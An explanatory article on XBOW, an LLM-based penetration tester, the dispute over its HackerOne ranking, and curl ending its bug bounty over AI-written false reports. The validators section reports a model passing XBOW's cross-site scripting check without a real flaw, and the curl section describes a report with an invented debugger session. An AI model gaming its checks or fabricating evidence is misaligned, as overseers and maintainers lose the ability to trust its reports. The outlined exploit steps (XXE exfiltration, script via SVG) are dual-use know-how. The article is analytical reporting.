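# XBOW's HackerOne results and the dispute over AI in bug bounties

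## How HackerOne ranks bug hunters, and how XBOW climbed its lists in 2025

XBOW is an automated penetration tester built on large language models. It attacks websites and other software to find security flaws before criminals do. In June 2025 its maker, also called XBOW, announced that the program had reached first place in the United States on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations receive reports of security flaws from outside researchers. In August the company claimed first place worldwide. Open-source maintainers were already sorting through many false reports that people had produced with language models. Security researchers disputed what XBOW's rank showed, and much of the argument concerns how HackerOne calculates its rankings.

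### What happens to a report

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) accepts the same kind of report but normally pays nothing. For both, the organisation publishes a scope, which HackerOne defines as the assets that outsiders may attack and any that are off limits.

Suppose a researcher notices that changing a number in the web address of a shop's order page brings up a stranger's order, and reports it. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, the report starts as "new", meaning nobody has read it. Reviewers then triage it, deciding whether the flaw is real, not already reported, in scope and serious. If they accept it, they mark the report "triaged", and it stays open while the shop works on a fix. The report closes as "resolved" when the matter is settled.

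Reports can also be closed with less favorable outcomes. A "duplicate" repeats something that another person reported first. An "informative" report contains something useful but doesn't call for an immediate fix. "Not applicable" means that there is no valid issue, and "spam" is the lowest category. Choosing between these categories is partly a matter of judgement. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programs reject reports, found preliminary evidence that nearly identical reports can receive different outcomes, and that reporters with a high reputation do slightly better.

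### Reputation, Signal and Impact

Reputation is HackerOne's running points total for each reporter. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, everyone starts at 100. Reporters gain 7 points when a program triages their report, but lose them if it closes as anything other than resolved. They gain nothing for an informative report, lose 5 points for a not-applicable one and lose 10 for spam. For a duplicate, they can gain 2 points, gain nothing or lose 5, depending mainly on what happened to the first report and whether it was already public. They lose nothing if they withdraw a report before triage.

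A bounty then adds 10, 15, 25 or 50 points, depending on how it compares with the program's average. A payment that is large for its program earns the same points whether that program usually pays a little or a lot. An older copy of HackerOne's *Reputation* lists the same points for each outcome and differs only slightly on a program's first ten bounties, so the figures very likely applied in 2025 too.

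HackerOne conceded in *Expanding Reputation* that this total "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and it added two averages to correct for that. Signal is the average reputation per report, from −10 to 7, and shows how often a reporter's reports are valid. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50, and shows how severe the findings are. Neither is a complete record. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, duplicates and informative reports don't affect Signal, so a reporter can file any number of them and keep a high score.

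This invented example shows how the three measures can differ over one quarter. Ana finds four critical flaws, each with a bounty far above the program's average. Ben finds twelve medium flaws, with bounties slightly below average, and also files four reports that are not applicable. Cem sends 35 valid reports to VDPs and earns no money.

| Reporter (invented) | Reputation gained | Signal | Impact |
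|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: 4 critical | 4 × (7 + 50) = 228 | 7 | 50 |
| Ben: 12 medium, 4 not applicable | 12 × (7 + 15) − 4 × 5 = 244 | 4 | 15 |
| Cem: 35 valid, unpaid | 35 × 7 = 245 | 7 | none |

Ben and Cem both outrank Ana on reputation. (HackerOne does exclude one class of program, "Essential VDPs", from earning points.)

The main lists rank people by reputation. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, visitors can filter them by bounty programs, VDPs or both, and by country, though the country lists include only reporters who have opted in. A separate list counts only points from high and critical findings. HackerOne resets the standings every three months so that newcomers can compete with people who have accumulated points for years. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* instead multiplies reputation by the reporter's percentile on Signal and on Impact, which would lower Ben's standing.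 A claim to be "first on HackerOne" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which list it refers to.

### From a benchmark to live targets

XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, previously led GitHub Next, GitHub's research and development division. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company first tried its system on existing hacking exercises from training providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab, and then on its own benchmark. In *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, de Moor (2024) described a test using 104 new problems that XBOW had commissioned from penetration-testing firms. Each is a small web application with a flaw and a "flag", a secret string that a tester can reach only by exploiting the flaw. XBOW gave the firms a list of flaw types to cover and left the design to them, wrote Nico Waisman (2024), XBOW's head of security, in *XBOW validation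 benchmarks*.

Five professional testers had 40 hours to work on the problems. The best of them solved 85% and the next best 59%. XBOW also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The time comparison slightly favors XBOW, because 40 hours was the testers' limit and de Moor does not report how quickly they solved the problems. Few of the problems are hard. *Mako* (2026), a paper on another automated attacker, counts 45 easy, 51 medium and 8 hard ones, so a system could score 92% without solving any hard problems.

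The benchmark measured whether a system could exploit a flaw in a single small application that was certain to contain one. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) lists aspects of real penetration testing that the benchmark leaves out, including reconnaissance, working out the scope, reporting to people, and defences that adapt. The benchmark also no longer separates good systems from very good ones. In Redpick's *XBOW CTF Lab* (2026), the maker of another tool reports solving all 104 problems by 16 March 2026.

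XBOW next tested its system on real open-source web applications, where it found previously unreported flaws, but XBOW had given it the source code each time. According to XBOW, people in the field then asked how the system would do against live production systems whose code it could not see. HackerOne had many such systems, and the companies that owned them would judge the reports.

### The hackbot rules

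In February 2025 HackerOne formally allowed hackbots, its term for AI systems that look for flaws and report them, on its platform. Its co-founder Michiel Prins set out the conditions in *Welcome, Hackbots*. A hackbot must follow each program's published policy and HackerOne's code of conduct. It may not yet operate fully autonomously. Human experts must investigate and confirm every suspected flaw before submitting it, whether to a bounty program or to a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP). The operator is responsible for whatever the hackbot does and collects any bounty.

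XBOW was already on the platform by then. The same post quotes its makers as saying they had sent 65 reports since September, 20 of them critical, and had reached 11th place in the US.

### How XBOW chose its targets

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and attacking them is expensive. De Moor told CyberScoop that running the system cost more than its bounties had so far brought in (*Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*). XBOW therefore put much of its work into deciding which targets to attack.

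XBOW began by using language models, with some manual curation, to parse the programs' scopes and policies, which organisations write in ordinary prose and in no standard form. This did not always work, and one program removed XBOW because its policy forbade automatic scanners. XBOW put the domains it extracted into a database and added their subdomains.

XBOW then scored each target. The factors it lists include the site's appearance, the presence of a web application firewall (a filter that blocks suspicious requests), login forms, the number of reachable pages and functions, and the underlying technology. Large companies also run many near-copies of the same site for testing or staging, and a flaw in one usually exists in the rest. To avoid attacking the same site repeatedly, XBOW grouped the copies in two ways. It compared page content using SimHash, which gives similar pages similar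 short fingerprints. It compared appearance by taking screenshots with a headless browser (one that software controls without a screen) and matching them with image-hashing software.

The search for flaws started only then. A person gives the system a web address and perhaps login credentials, de Moor told CyberScoop, and "off it goes". It works within a time budget, and if a task needs more than 100 attempts, the engineers take that as a sign that something needs adjusting. The system's findings went through an automatic check, and XBOW's security team reviewed each report that passed before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. XBOW describes the findings themselves as fully automated.

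### Validators

XBOW calls the automatic check a validator. Some validators use a language model, and others are ordinary code written for one type of flaw. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on AI at XBOW, argued for ordinary code at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

The obvious alternative is to ask a language model whether the flaw is real. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, reported that this produces very high rates of false positives, and explained why with a textbook problem from medicine. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, so only 99 of the 10,098 positive results, or about 1%, are correct.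 Dolan-Gavitt argues that flaws are rare too, so unless a checker is extraordinarily accurate, nearly all the flaws it confirms will be false.

How well this argument applies depends on how common real flaws are among the claims being checked. The figure of one in 10,000 comes from the medical example and is not a measured rate of flaws. A validator checks only claims that an agent has already singled out, so real flaws should be much more common among them. But a second language model may well be misled by whatever misled the first. An agent can also be wrong after running commands to confirm its own finding. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, a quoting mistake in an agent's command made it read its own password file, which it took for the server's.

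XBOW responded by splitting the job between the agent, which has to produce evidence in a fixed form, and code with no AI in it, which tests that evidence.

Cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker insert a script into a web page and have it run in another visitor's browser, is the clearest case. XBOW's agent gives the validator a web address, plus a saved browser session if the flaw is behind a login, and the validator opens the address in a headless browser. If a dialog box appears with the agreed message and comes from the expected site, the script ran and the flaw is real. A language model that judged the finding by reading the page's code could easily be wrong, because many sites return the attacker's text in a harmless form that the browser displays but doesn't run.

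Other flaws allow similar tests:

- For an open redirect, where a trusted site can be made to forward visitors elsewhere, the code checks that the browser starts on the target and ends on a domain that XBOW chose.
- For SQL injection, where an attacker's input reaches the database as a command, the agent supplies one request that should make the database pause for one second and another for five, and the code times both.

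These checks are reliable only if they are well designed. In June 2025, in the Hacker News thread *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, Dolan-Gavitt wrote that exploits are "hard evidence that the LLM can't fake". The Black Hat slides include three cases where a model got past the cross-site scripting validator without a real flaw. In one, the validator did not check what kind of address it was opening, so the model supplied an address that was itself a script. The script made the dialog box appear without involving the target site.

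The most reliable check is a planted flag. The tester hides a long random string where an attacker should not be able to reach it, and an agent that returns the string must have found a way in, because the string is too long to guess. Using planted flags and other validators, XBOW attacked thousands of applications from the software library Docker Hub and reported 174 flaws, 46% of which were reflected cross-site scripting. But planting a flag requires access to the target, which XBOW did not have on HackerOne, so there it had to rely on checks that need no cooperation from the target's owner. Dolan-Gavitt rated the checks for cross-site scripting, open redirects and cache poisoning as good for bug bounties, and expected somewhat more false positives from those for SQL injection, reading of server files and remote code execution. De Moor similarly told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate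 ranged from 0 to 10% depending on the type of flaw, so the "zero" in the talk's title is an aspiration for bounty programs.

Some flaws can't be checked automatically at all, such as the one in the shop's order page. A program can confirm that the server returned the page, but not that the person requesting it had no right to see it, because that depends on what the shop intended. The same is true of business-logic flaws, where every step works as written but the sequence lets someone do something they shouldn't. Even a captured flag doesn't always prove a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt noted that many home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on them.

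Such flaws can be checked with enough inside knowledge. XBOW found an authorisation bypass in the project-management software Redmine after people had planted flags in it by hand. The benchmark in *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) automates the check for business-logic flaws, but it needs a written specification of who may do what and monitoring inside the application, neither of which an outside bug hunter has. By June 2026 XBOW (2026) was checking complex business-logic findings against a generated threat model, while most of its other checks remained deterministic.

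### Which lists XBOW led

XBOW announced its first place in the US on 24 June 2025, the same day as a $75 million funding round. The exact day it took the lead is uncertain, since de Moor (2025), in *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights*, says only "earlier this year". A commenter in the *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* thread found XBOW on top of the US list for the second quarter of 2025, which still had six days to run when XBOW made its announcement. HackerOne confirmed the ranking a few weeks later, when Prins wrote in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW had topped the US leaderboard "measured by reputation", which means by points and not by Signal or Impact. TechSpot (2025) put its score nearly 25% above that of the closest human.

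None of these accounts specifies the program filter. The filter matters because, according to XBOW, most of its triaged but unresolved reports were with vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs).

XBOW's claim to first place worldwide is harder to check. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), a post dated 18 August, states that XBOW had reached "#1 globally in Q2" the week before, just ahead of Black Hat. The second quarter had ended on 30 June and the conference on 7 August, so Waisman presumably wrote the text some time before it appeared. He does not identify the list or explain how the ranking changed after the quarter had ended. Over the same summer, HackerOne began to rank individuals and collectives separately, as it announced in *Hacking in the Age of AI*, and a company like XBOW belongs among the collectives. Prins's confirmation covers the US list only, so the global first place is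 supported only by XBOW's own statement. Waisman also wrote that the climb was over, and that XBOW would keep testing experimental features on HackerOne but now focus on paying customers.

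## The dispute over XBOW's first place, June to August 2025

Much of the dispute turned on a tally that XBOW itself published when it announced its first place in June. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports to HackerOne programs. The outcomes it listed add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged, not yet resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
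| Pending review | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

In the same post, XBOW claimed that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real issue, which contradicts its own figures. Programs had accepted 433 reports (41%), while 453 (43%) had been closed as duplicate, informative or not applicable. The other 158 were waiting for a decision.

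The 43% overstates XBOW's error rate, because a duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and XBOW's staff closed most of the 36 not-applicable reports themselves. The 209 informative reports are harder to interpret. XBOW says many of them went to programs whose policies excluded flaws in third-party products, or whole classes of flaw such as cache poisoning. This is plausible, since *From Reviewers' Lens*, which sorted the reasons for rejecting one common type of report, includes third-party and scope problems among the grounds for an informative closure. But it also includes false positives and problems that reviewers couldn't reproduce, and XBOW didn't say how many of its reports were closed for each reason. If all the duplicates were real, the share of false reports among the 886 with a decision was between about 4%, if none of the informative reports were false,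 and 28%, if all of them were.

Results also varied widely between programs. In the Hacker News thread about the announcement, which the site frontpage reproduces, a commenter posted XBOW's record with two large companies. Walt Disney had closed 24 reports, 22 of them as valid, while AT&T had closed 43, only 3 of them as valid. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, posting as moyix, a username that appears in Dolan-Gavitt's Black Hat slides, replied that many closures resulted from program policies or from another researcher reporting the same flaw at the same time. Another commenter added that AT&T's program covers far fewer sites than Disney's and excludes more.

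### How serious the findings were

XBOW also published severity ratings, which it attributed to the program owners. Over the previous 90 days they had rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third were high or critical.

These ratings cover 885 reports, but only 591 of XBOW's reports were resolved, triaged, new or pending, and that count isn't limited to 90 days. If both counts describe the same set, at least 294 of the rated reports had closed as duplicate, informative or not applicable. The 885 is also one short of the 886 reports with a decision of any kind, which may be a coincidence. So the ratings don't establish that XBOW found 54 critical flaws that were both previously unreported and accepted.

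HackerOne's Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that some hunters make a living from many small bugs and others from a few critical ones, and that XBOW resembled the first group. According to the article, XBOW had "a reputation score of around 17", which reflected a focus on bugs of low and medium severity.

That number is almost certainly not reputation, since every reporter starts at 100 points. It can't be Signal, because Signal's maximum is 7. But 17 is plausible for Impact, the average number of points per bounty. A reporter would score exactly 17 if four-fifths of the bounties were slightly below their program's average (15 points each) and one-fifth were somewhat above it (25 points each). This fits Prins's description, but only for part of XBOW's work, because HackerOne calculates Impact solely from programs that offer bounties. The score leaves out the vulnerability disclosure programs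 (VDPs), which received most of XBOW's triaged reports.

### Flaws that are easy to test for

Other critics focused on the kinds of flaws XBOW found. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart, Electronic Arts and the US government, pointed to the badges on XBOW's HackerOne profile. These were for flaws such as data leaks, cross-site scripting and command injection, which Koran called "surface material" that automation can find. Casey Ellis, the founder of HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such tools find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm with software.

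Prins agreed about the pattern, saying in an interview published by HackerOne that hackbots do consistently well on flaws with predictable behavior. One example Prins gave was remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server, so a flaw that is easy to confirm can still be very serious. Prins thought business logic flaws were very hard for AI, because it has to understand what the application is for before it can spot a loophole. XBOW's researchers didn't really dispute this, since their validators had trouble with such flaws too.

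*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), a LessWrong post by the founder of a company in the same field, later made a harsher version of the criticism, reporting that about 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting. The founder got the figure from a colleague who had used the leaderboard's category filter while XBOW was listed. If the figure is right, XBOW's work was unusually concentrated, since cross-site scripting makes up 13.8% of the publicly disclosed HackerOne reports in *From Reviewers' Lens*. Dolan-Gavitt had conceded in the Hacker News thread that XBOW had found a lot of cross-site scripting, and said this was mainly because the flaw is very common.

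De Moor rejected the view that XBOW found only simple flaws and told CyberScoop that the company would release more complex examples. Two findings that XBOW wrote up in June illustrate the kind of flaw it meant.

The first was in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product for connecting remotely to an organisation's network. *Breaking the Shield* (Muñoz, 2025) describes how XBOW found it. The system was looking for cross-site scripting and found none on the login page, so it tried other GlobalProtect addresses, drawing on the language model's knowledge of the product. One returned a single line of XML, a format for structured data, with a message that there was no configuration. Muñoz, who works at XBOW, would probably have moved on then, but thought a tester familiar with such products might have tried some well-chosen parameters. XBOW tried some and found one whose value appeared unaltered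 in the response.

Its first scripts still didn't run, because browsers treat XML differently from an ordinary web page. XBOW eventually put the script inside an SVG image, which is valid XML and can contain code. It then found the same weakness in a second parameter and at a second address. When Palo Alto Networks released a filter to block the attack, XBOW got past it within minutes.

This took persistence and some skill, and XBOW counted more than 2,000 affected hosts. But Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS* rates the flaw's severity at only 2.0 out of 10 (low), or 5.5 (medium) for customers who have enabled the Clientless VPN feature. The victim has to click on a malicious link, and the main danger is phishing.

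The other finding was an XML external entity flaw in Akamai's CloudTest software. This kind of flaw lets an attacker send XML that makes the server open a file and insert its contents. Jurado (2025) recounts in *CVE-2025-49493* that an error message revealed the flaw by showing that the server had tried to read one of its own system files. XBOW tried several ways to extract the contents, but they failed. It then placed further instructions on its own server and had CloudTest fetch them. These made CloudTest read its list of user accounts and then try to open a nonexistent file whose name included that list. CloudTest couldn't find the file, and its error message printed the file name, including the list.

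Jurado calls this flaw critical but writes that it "wasn't complex to exploit". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49493* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database, gives it a severity score of 5.8, which is medium.

Both findings counted as new for a bounty program because the owners didn't know about them and had to fix them. Neither was a new kind of flaw, and the public entries for both use existing categories from the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A defender of XBOW in the Hacker News thread, posting as hinterlands, wrote that leading researchers prefer to work on new attack techniques and on flaws that affect whole ecosystems. XBOW's published examples are closer to ecosystem-wide flaws than to new techniques, since each affected many organisations.

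Jurado mentions that several companies with bounty programs were running CloudTest, and that XBOW notified every affected customer. A single flaw in a vendor's product can therefore lead to several reports, which makes the tally harder to interpret. XBOW didn't say how many of its reports shared a cause.

### Volume, unpaid programs and a funded company

The objection that the ranking favors volume is easy to check against the points system. At 7 points each, XBOW's 433 accepted reports would be worth 3,031 points before any bounties. Someone who found only critical flaws, and received the top bounty each time, would need about 53 of them to match that. (XBOW's real total would differ, because some VDPs award no points and the reports may span more than one quarter.)

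XBOW's 453 unsuccessful reports would have lowered its scores very little. Most of them carry no point penalty under HackerOne's rules, and few affect Signal, so XBOW's Signal score could still have been high.

Unpaid programs make the comparison even harder. A commenter who had co-founded a company in the field argued that people who live on bounties can't spend much time on unpaid vulnerability disclosure programs, which leaves plenty of easy flaws there. If so, XBOW faced less competition for many of its points. According to *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, XBOW's profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024, well below what professional hunters make. The post acknowledges that XBOW never claimed to lead on earnings.

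Hinterlands accepted most of this and called the "best hacker" reading of the result something of a marketing gimmick, but still thought the result important because there are a great many easy flaws that the best researchers don't want to spend time on and consultancies can't fully cover. A tool that found them cheaply, with few false positives, would be valuable even if it never matched an expert. This seems to me the fairest reading of what volume on HackerOne can show, though in 2025 it was still unclear whether a tool could find these flaws cheaply.

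Several of CyberScoop's sources also objected to ranking a company's tool against individual people. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter answered a similar complaint by pointing out that the company's staff hadn't led the leaderboard before they had the AI. Another, who worked on a competing open-source tool, replied that some of XBOW's staff had already been top-ranked hunters.

In response to such complaints, HackerOne announced on 5 August 2025 that its leaderboard would list individual researchers separately from "AI-powered collectives". Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW was a company with several people and venture funding behind it. The split was not based on AI use, since many individual hackers use AI too. The change addressed only the comparison between companies and individuals. The main list in HackerOne's documentation still ranks by reputation, so it still favors volume.

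### Whether a high reputation helps a report

Reputation might also influence the decisions it is supposed to summarise. *From Reviewers' Lens* tested this on 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports. It used a language model to measure how similar the texts were, and found 259 pairs that described nearly the same weakness but had received different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (59.85%), and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25.48%. The two had equal reputations in the rest.

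The researchers also trained a model to predict whether reviewers would accept a report. Among the reports it predicted would be rejected, reviewers had accepted 59.26% of those from reporters with above-median reputation, but only 31.21% of those from the rest.

Favoritism is only one possible cause of the large gap. Experienced hunters may supply better evidence in videos and attachments, which the text comparison ignored. The programs may also have different standards. In the paper's main example, Palo Alto Software (unrelated to Palo Alto Networks) fixed a flaw that Kubernetes dismissed as harmless on its own site. Accepted reports also raise a reporter's reputation, which could explain some of the correlation. The study doesn't examine XBOW's reports, but if reviewers do favor well-known reporters, a lead on the leaderboard would make later reports more likely to be accepted and so help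 maintain the lead.

### "No human input"

XBOW said in its announcement that the system "requires no human input", although people helped parse the programs' policies, gave the system its targets and reviewed every finding before submission. Ellis described the system as "autonomous within the scope you set for it", which is more accurate than XBOW's phrase.

HackerOne required the final review, so the review itself doesn't show that the system needed it. It would be more useful to know how many findings the reviewers rejected. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter called eeeeeeehio responded to XBOW's remark that it was a privilege to review new exploits every morning by asking how much of the morning this took and what percentage of the exploits were real. Nobody from XBOW answered in the thread.

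De Moor's range of 0 to 10% for false positives is the closest available indication of how much the reviewers filtered out. If the rate was 10% throughout and the reviewers caught every false finding, they would have discarded about 118 candidates to arrive at 1,060 reports, which is a small share. But they may also have dropped real flaws that looked too minor to report, which this estimate doesn't count, and *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* raises the possibility that they were choosing the most interesting findings.

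XBOW's bounties didn't cover its running costs, but XBOW wrote that it also used the results to measure its progress and to collect records of the system's work that it could use to improve its models.

### Who had to check the reports

One commenter in the thread worried that hundreds of AI-written reports would drive people away from maintaining open-source software. Dolan-Gavitt replied that all of XBOW's reports "came with executable proof of the vulnerabilities", and contrasted them with the hallucinated reports sent to the developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

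This is a good answer to the worry about invented flaws, because a reviewer who can run an exploit doesn't have to spend hours working out whether the flaw exists. But reviewers also have to decide whether the flaw is new, in scope and serious enough to fix, and a working exploit often doesn't show any of that. Reviewers at each program still had to read XBOW's 208 duplicates, which were presumably mostly real flaws, and its 209 informative reports, many of which were also real according to XBOW.

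Some of that work was avoidable, because XBOW sent reports that the programs' published policies excluded, even though it had processed those policies before choosing targets. The clearest case is the program that removed XBOW for breaking its ban on automatic scanners. One critic in the thread complained of hundreds of refused reports and suggested that XBOW should at least search the rules properly.

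Another commenter blamed the 1,060 reports for the fact that a single hand-written report had been waiting weeks for triage. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, posting as tptacek, argued that the wait was fair if the reports ahead in the queue were valid. He added that the average HackerOne submission from a person is extremely poor, and that XBOW's had at least been vetted. Neither side had figures for the time that programs spent on XBOW's reports, so the argument about the burden relied on anecdotes.

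### XBOW stops pursuing rank

On 18 August 2025, less than two weeks after HackerOne announced the separate lists, XBOW said it was no longer trying to climb them. Waisman wrote that the company had joined HackerOne to find out whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, and considered the question "decisively answered". He argued that the system would be most useful for testing software before release, which is work for paying customers rather than for a bounty platform.

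The post doesn't address the objections about volume or unpaid programs. On business logic, Waisman came close to agreeing with the critics. He wrote that XBOW was meant to take over human testers' routine work rather than replace them, leaving them free for new classes of vulnerability and "the application-specific bugs that matter most".

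## False AI reports and the end of curl's bounty, 2024 to January 2026

Dolan-Gavitt contrasted XBOW's reports with hallucinated ones from other people, which concerned a different kind of target. XBOW tested live websites, while the people who wrote to curl made claims about its source code, which anyone can download and paste into a chatbot.

The curl project makes a command-line program and a code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars and games consoles use curl, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are up to 30 billion copies, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of his February 2026 talk. The project has one full-time employee, according to Stenberg's slides of the same title (2026). Seven people handle its security reports, most with only a few hours a week for curl.

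In April 2019 curl opened a bounty program on HackerOne, with rewards from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Reporters sent their findings privately, and the security team decided whether each was a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither.

### The first false reports

Stenberg first complained about AI-written reports in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. By then, the program had received 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and closed another 77 as informative, which usually meant an ordinary bug. The other 66% were neither, but they had taken little time because bad reports were easy to recognise. Stenberg wrote that language models made bad reports harder to recognise, so the team spent longer on them.

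Stenberg gave two examples. In autumn 2023, someone reported that the details of an unpublished curl flaw had leaked. The reporter mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and Stenberg quickly closed the report. The second report, that December, described a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. It was well written, proposed a fix and came from an account with a decent HackerOne reputation. Stenberg read the code three times and couldn't find the flaw. He questioned the reporter repeatedly, got more invented details back, and closed the report that afternoon.

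Stenberg didn't rule out AI for finding flaws. He expected better tools to appear, and thought that even a little intelligent human checking would greatly improve their results.

### A report with invented evidence

On 4 May 2025 an account called evilginx reported a high-severity flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. HTTP/3 divides a connection into streams so that several files can travel at once. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), evilginx claimed that a malicious server could tell curl that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory and perhaps let an attacker run commands.

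The report came with code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack and a session in GDB, a debugger used to pause a program and inspect its memory. In the session, curl crashes inside a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and a processor register contains `0x4141414141414141`, which is the letter A repeated eight times. The server code sends long runs of the same letter, so the register value looks like proof that the attacker's data has overwritten curl's memory.

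According to Stenberg's slides, the function doesn't exist, the crash doesn't happen, and the debugger session and register contents are made up. One clue in the text is that the crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", as if nobody had yet observed it. Another is that the identifiers in the report's patch for the server software, `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, look like placeholders rather than the random-looking strings that version-control software generates. Even so, Stenberg said in his talk that he had wasted "far too much time" on the report.

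In Gooding's *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (2025), the security researcher Harry Sintonen said that when people questioned the reporter, the reporter said the code was in some older or newer version and cited revisions that don't exist. Sintonen also alleged that other organisations had paid the same account because a bounty cost them less than an expert's analysis. According to Gooding, the reporter eventually closed the curl report as not applicable, so the account lost no reputation.

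### Why disproving a report takes so long

Running a working exploit is enough to confirm a flaw, but a failed exploit doesn't rule one out, because curl can be built with different optional libraries and on different operating systems, and a flaw may appear in only one combination. A function that seems to be missing may have another name in another version, or belong to one of those libraries. So a reviewer has to read the relevant code and understand it well enough to rule the flaw out. The reporter may reply to each question with another long, confident answer that took seconds to generate. XBOW's validators run the exploit before anyone sends a report, whereas evilginx left that work to curl's maintainers.

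In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight had arrived in the previous week, which would mean 12 to 96 hours of work for a team whose part-time members might each have three hours a week. These figures are rough because the team doesn't record its time, but they are similar to the estimate of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time quoted in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Security reports also take priority over other work on curl, so a false one delays fixes for real bugs.

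### Bans in May, praise in September

The HTTP/3 report finally drove Stenberg to act, according to heise online's *cURL maintainer* (2025). Within days he announced that everyone reporting a flaw would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent AI slop. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Stenberg added that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help.

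Neither measure worked well. Reporters admitted using AI in the first three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. People could get around a ban by opening a new account, which is also why a lower reputation score didn't deter them.

But over the following months, curl began to receive good reports from people using AI. On 11 August Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for flaws, reported a real vulnerability. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, called it the first accurate report to curl that seemed to have been made with AI, though he didn't know how much of the work people had done. In September the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort, of the security company Aisle, reported another confirmed vulnerability that month and later sent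 lists of possible problems too.

One of the bugs these tools found was in a function that handles secure logins. If a server sent a message of the wrong length, the function stopped before releasing a block of memory, so a hostile server could make curl use more and more memory. The mistake had been in the code for over a decade, although curl's developers routinely ran several conventional analysers and fixed everything they flagged.

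By mid-October the team had worked through 809 possible issues from the two researchers and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. He still called the findings "truly awesome", explaining that few were complete false positives and that many of the ones he dismissed were too minor to fix or still taught him something. It probably also helped that Rogers and Fort sent their leads in long lists, so curl did not have to treat each one as a separate emergency. The false reports kept arriving throughout this period.

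### The end of the bounty

The program still received valid reports in its last weeks. Nine reports arrived in the week before *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, and the team confirmed one. Stenberg wrote that reporters now almost always used AI, which made their reports needlessly long, and one ran to 736 lines. A week later, in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, he counted six vulnerabilities awaiting publication, all of low or medium severity. But 20 reports arrived in the first three weeks of January. Seven of them came within 16 hours, and none of the seven was a vulnerability.

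On 26 January, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program would stop at the end of the month. It had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000. (HackerOne's page for curl shows only $16,300, as The Stack noted, so most of the money presumably went through another channel.) The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

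The rewards were cheap, at roughly $1,150 per vulnerability, but Stenberg objected to the wasted time and the strain on the people who had to read the reports. He hoped fewer people would send them without the money. In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), curl blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Rogers, whose AI-assisted findings Stenberg had praised, also supported ending the payments, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

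Stenberg blamed people as well as AI. In July he had complained of "human slop", reports as bad as the AI ones but with no obvious signs of AI use. In some examples from his slides, people warned curl that they had found its code repository, which is public. Others reported that curl could read local files through a `file://` address, which is the purpose of such addresses.

Many people suggested charging reporters a fee and refunding it for valid reports. Stenberg agreed that this would probably reduce the number of false reports, but thought it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting such fees, and he didn't want to manage the money.

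### How far AI explains the fall

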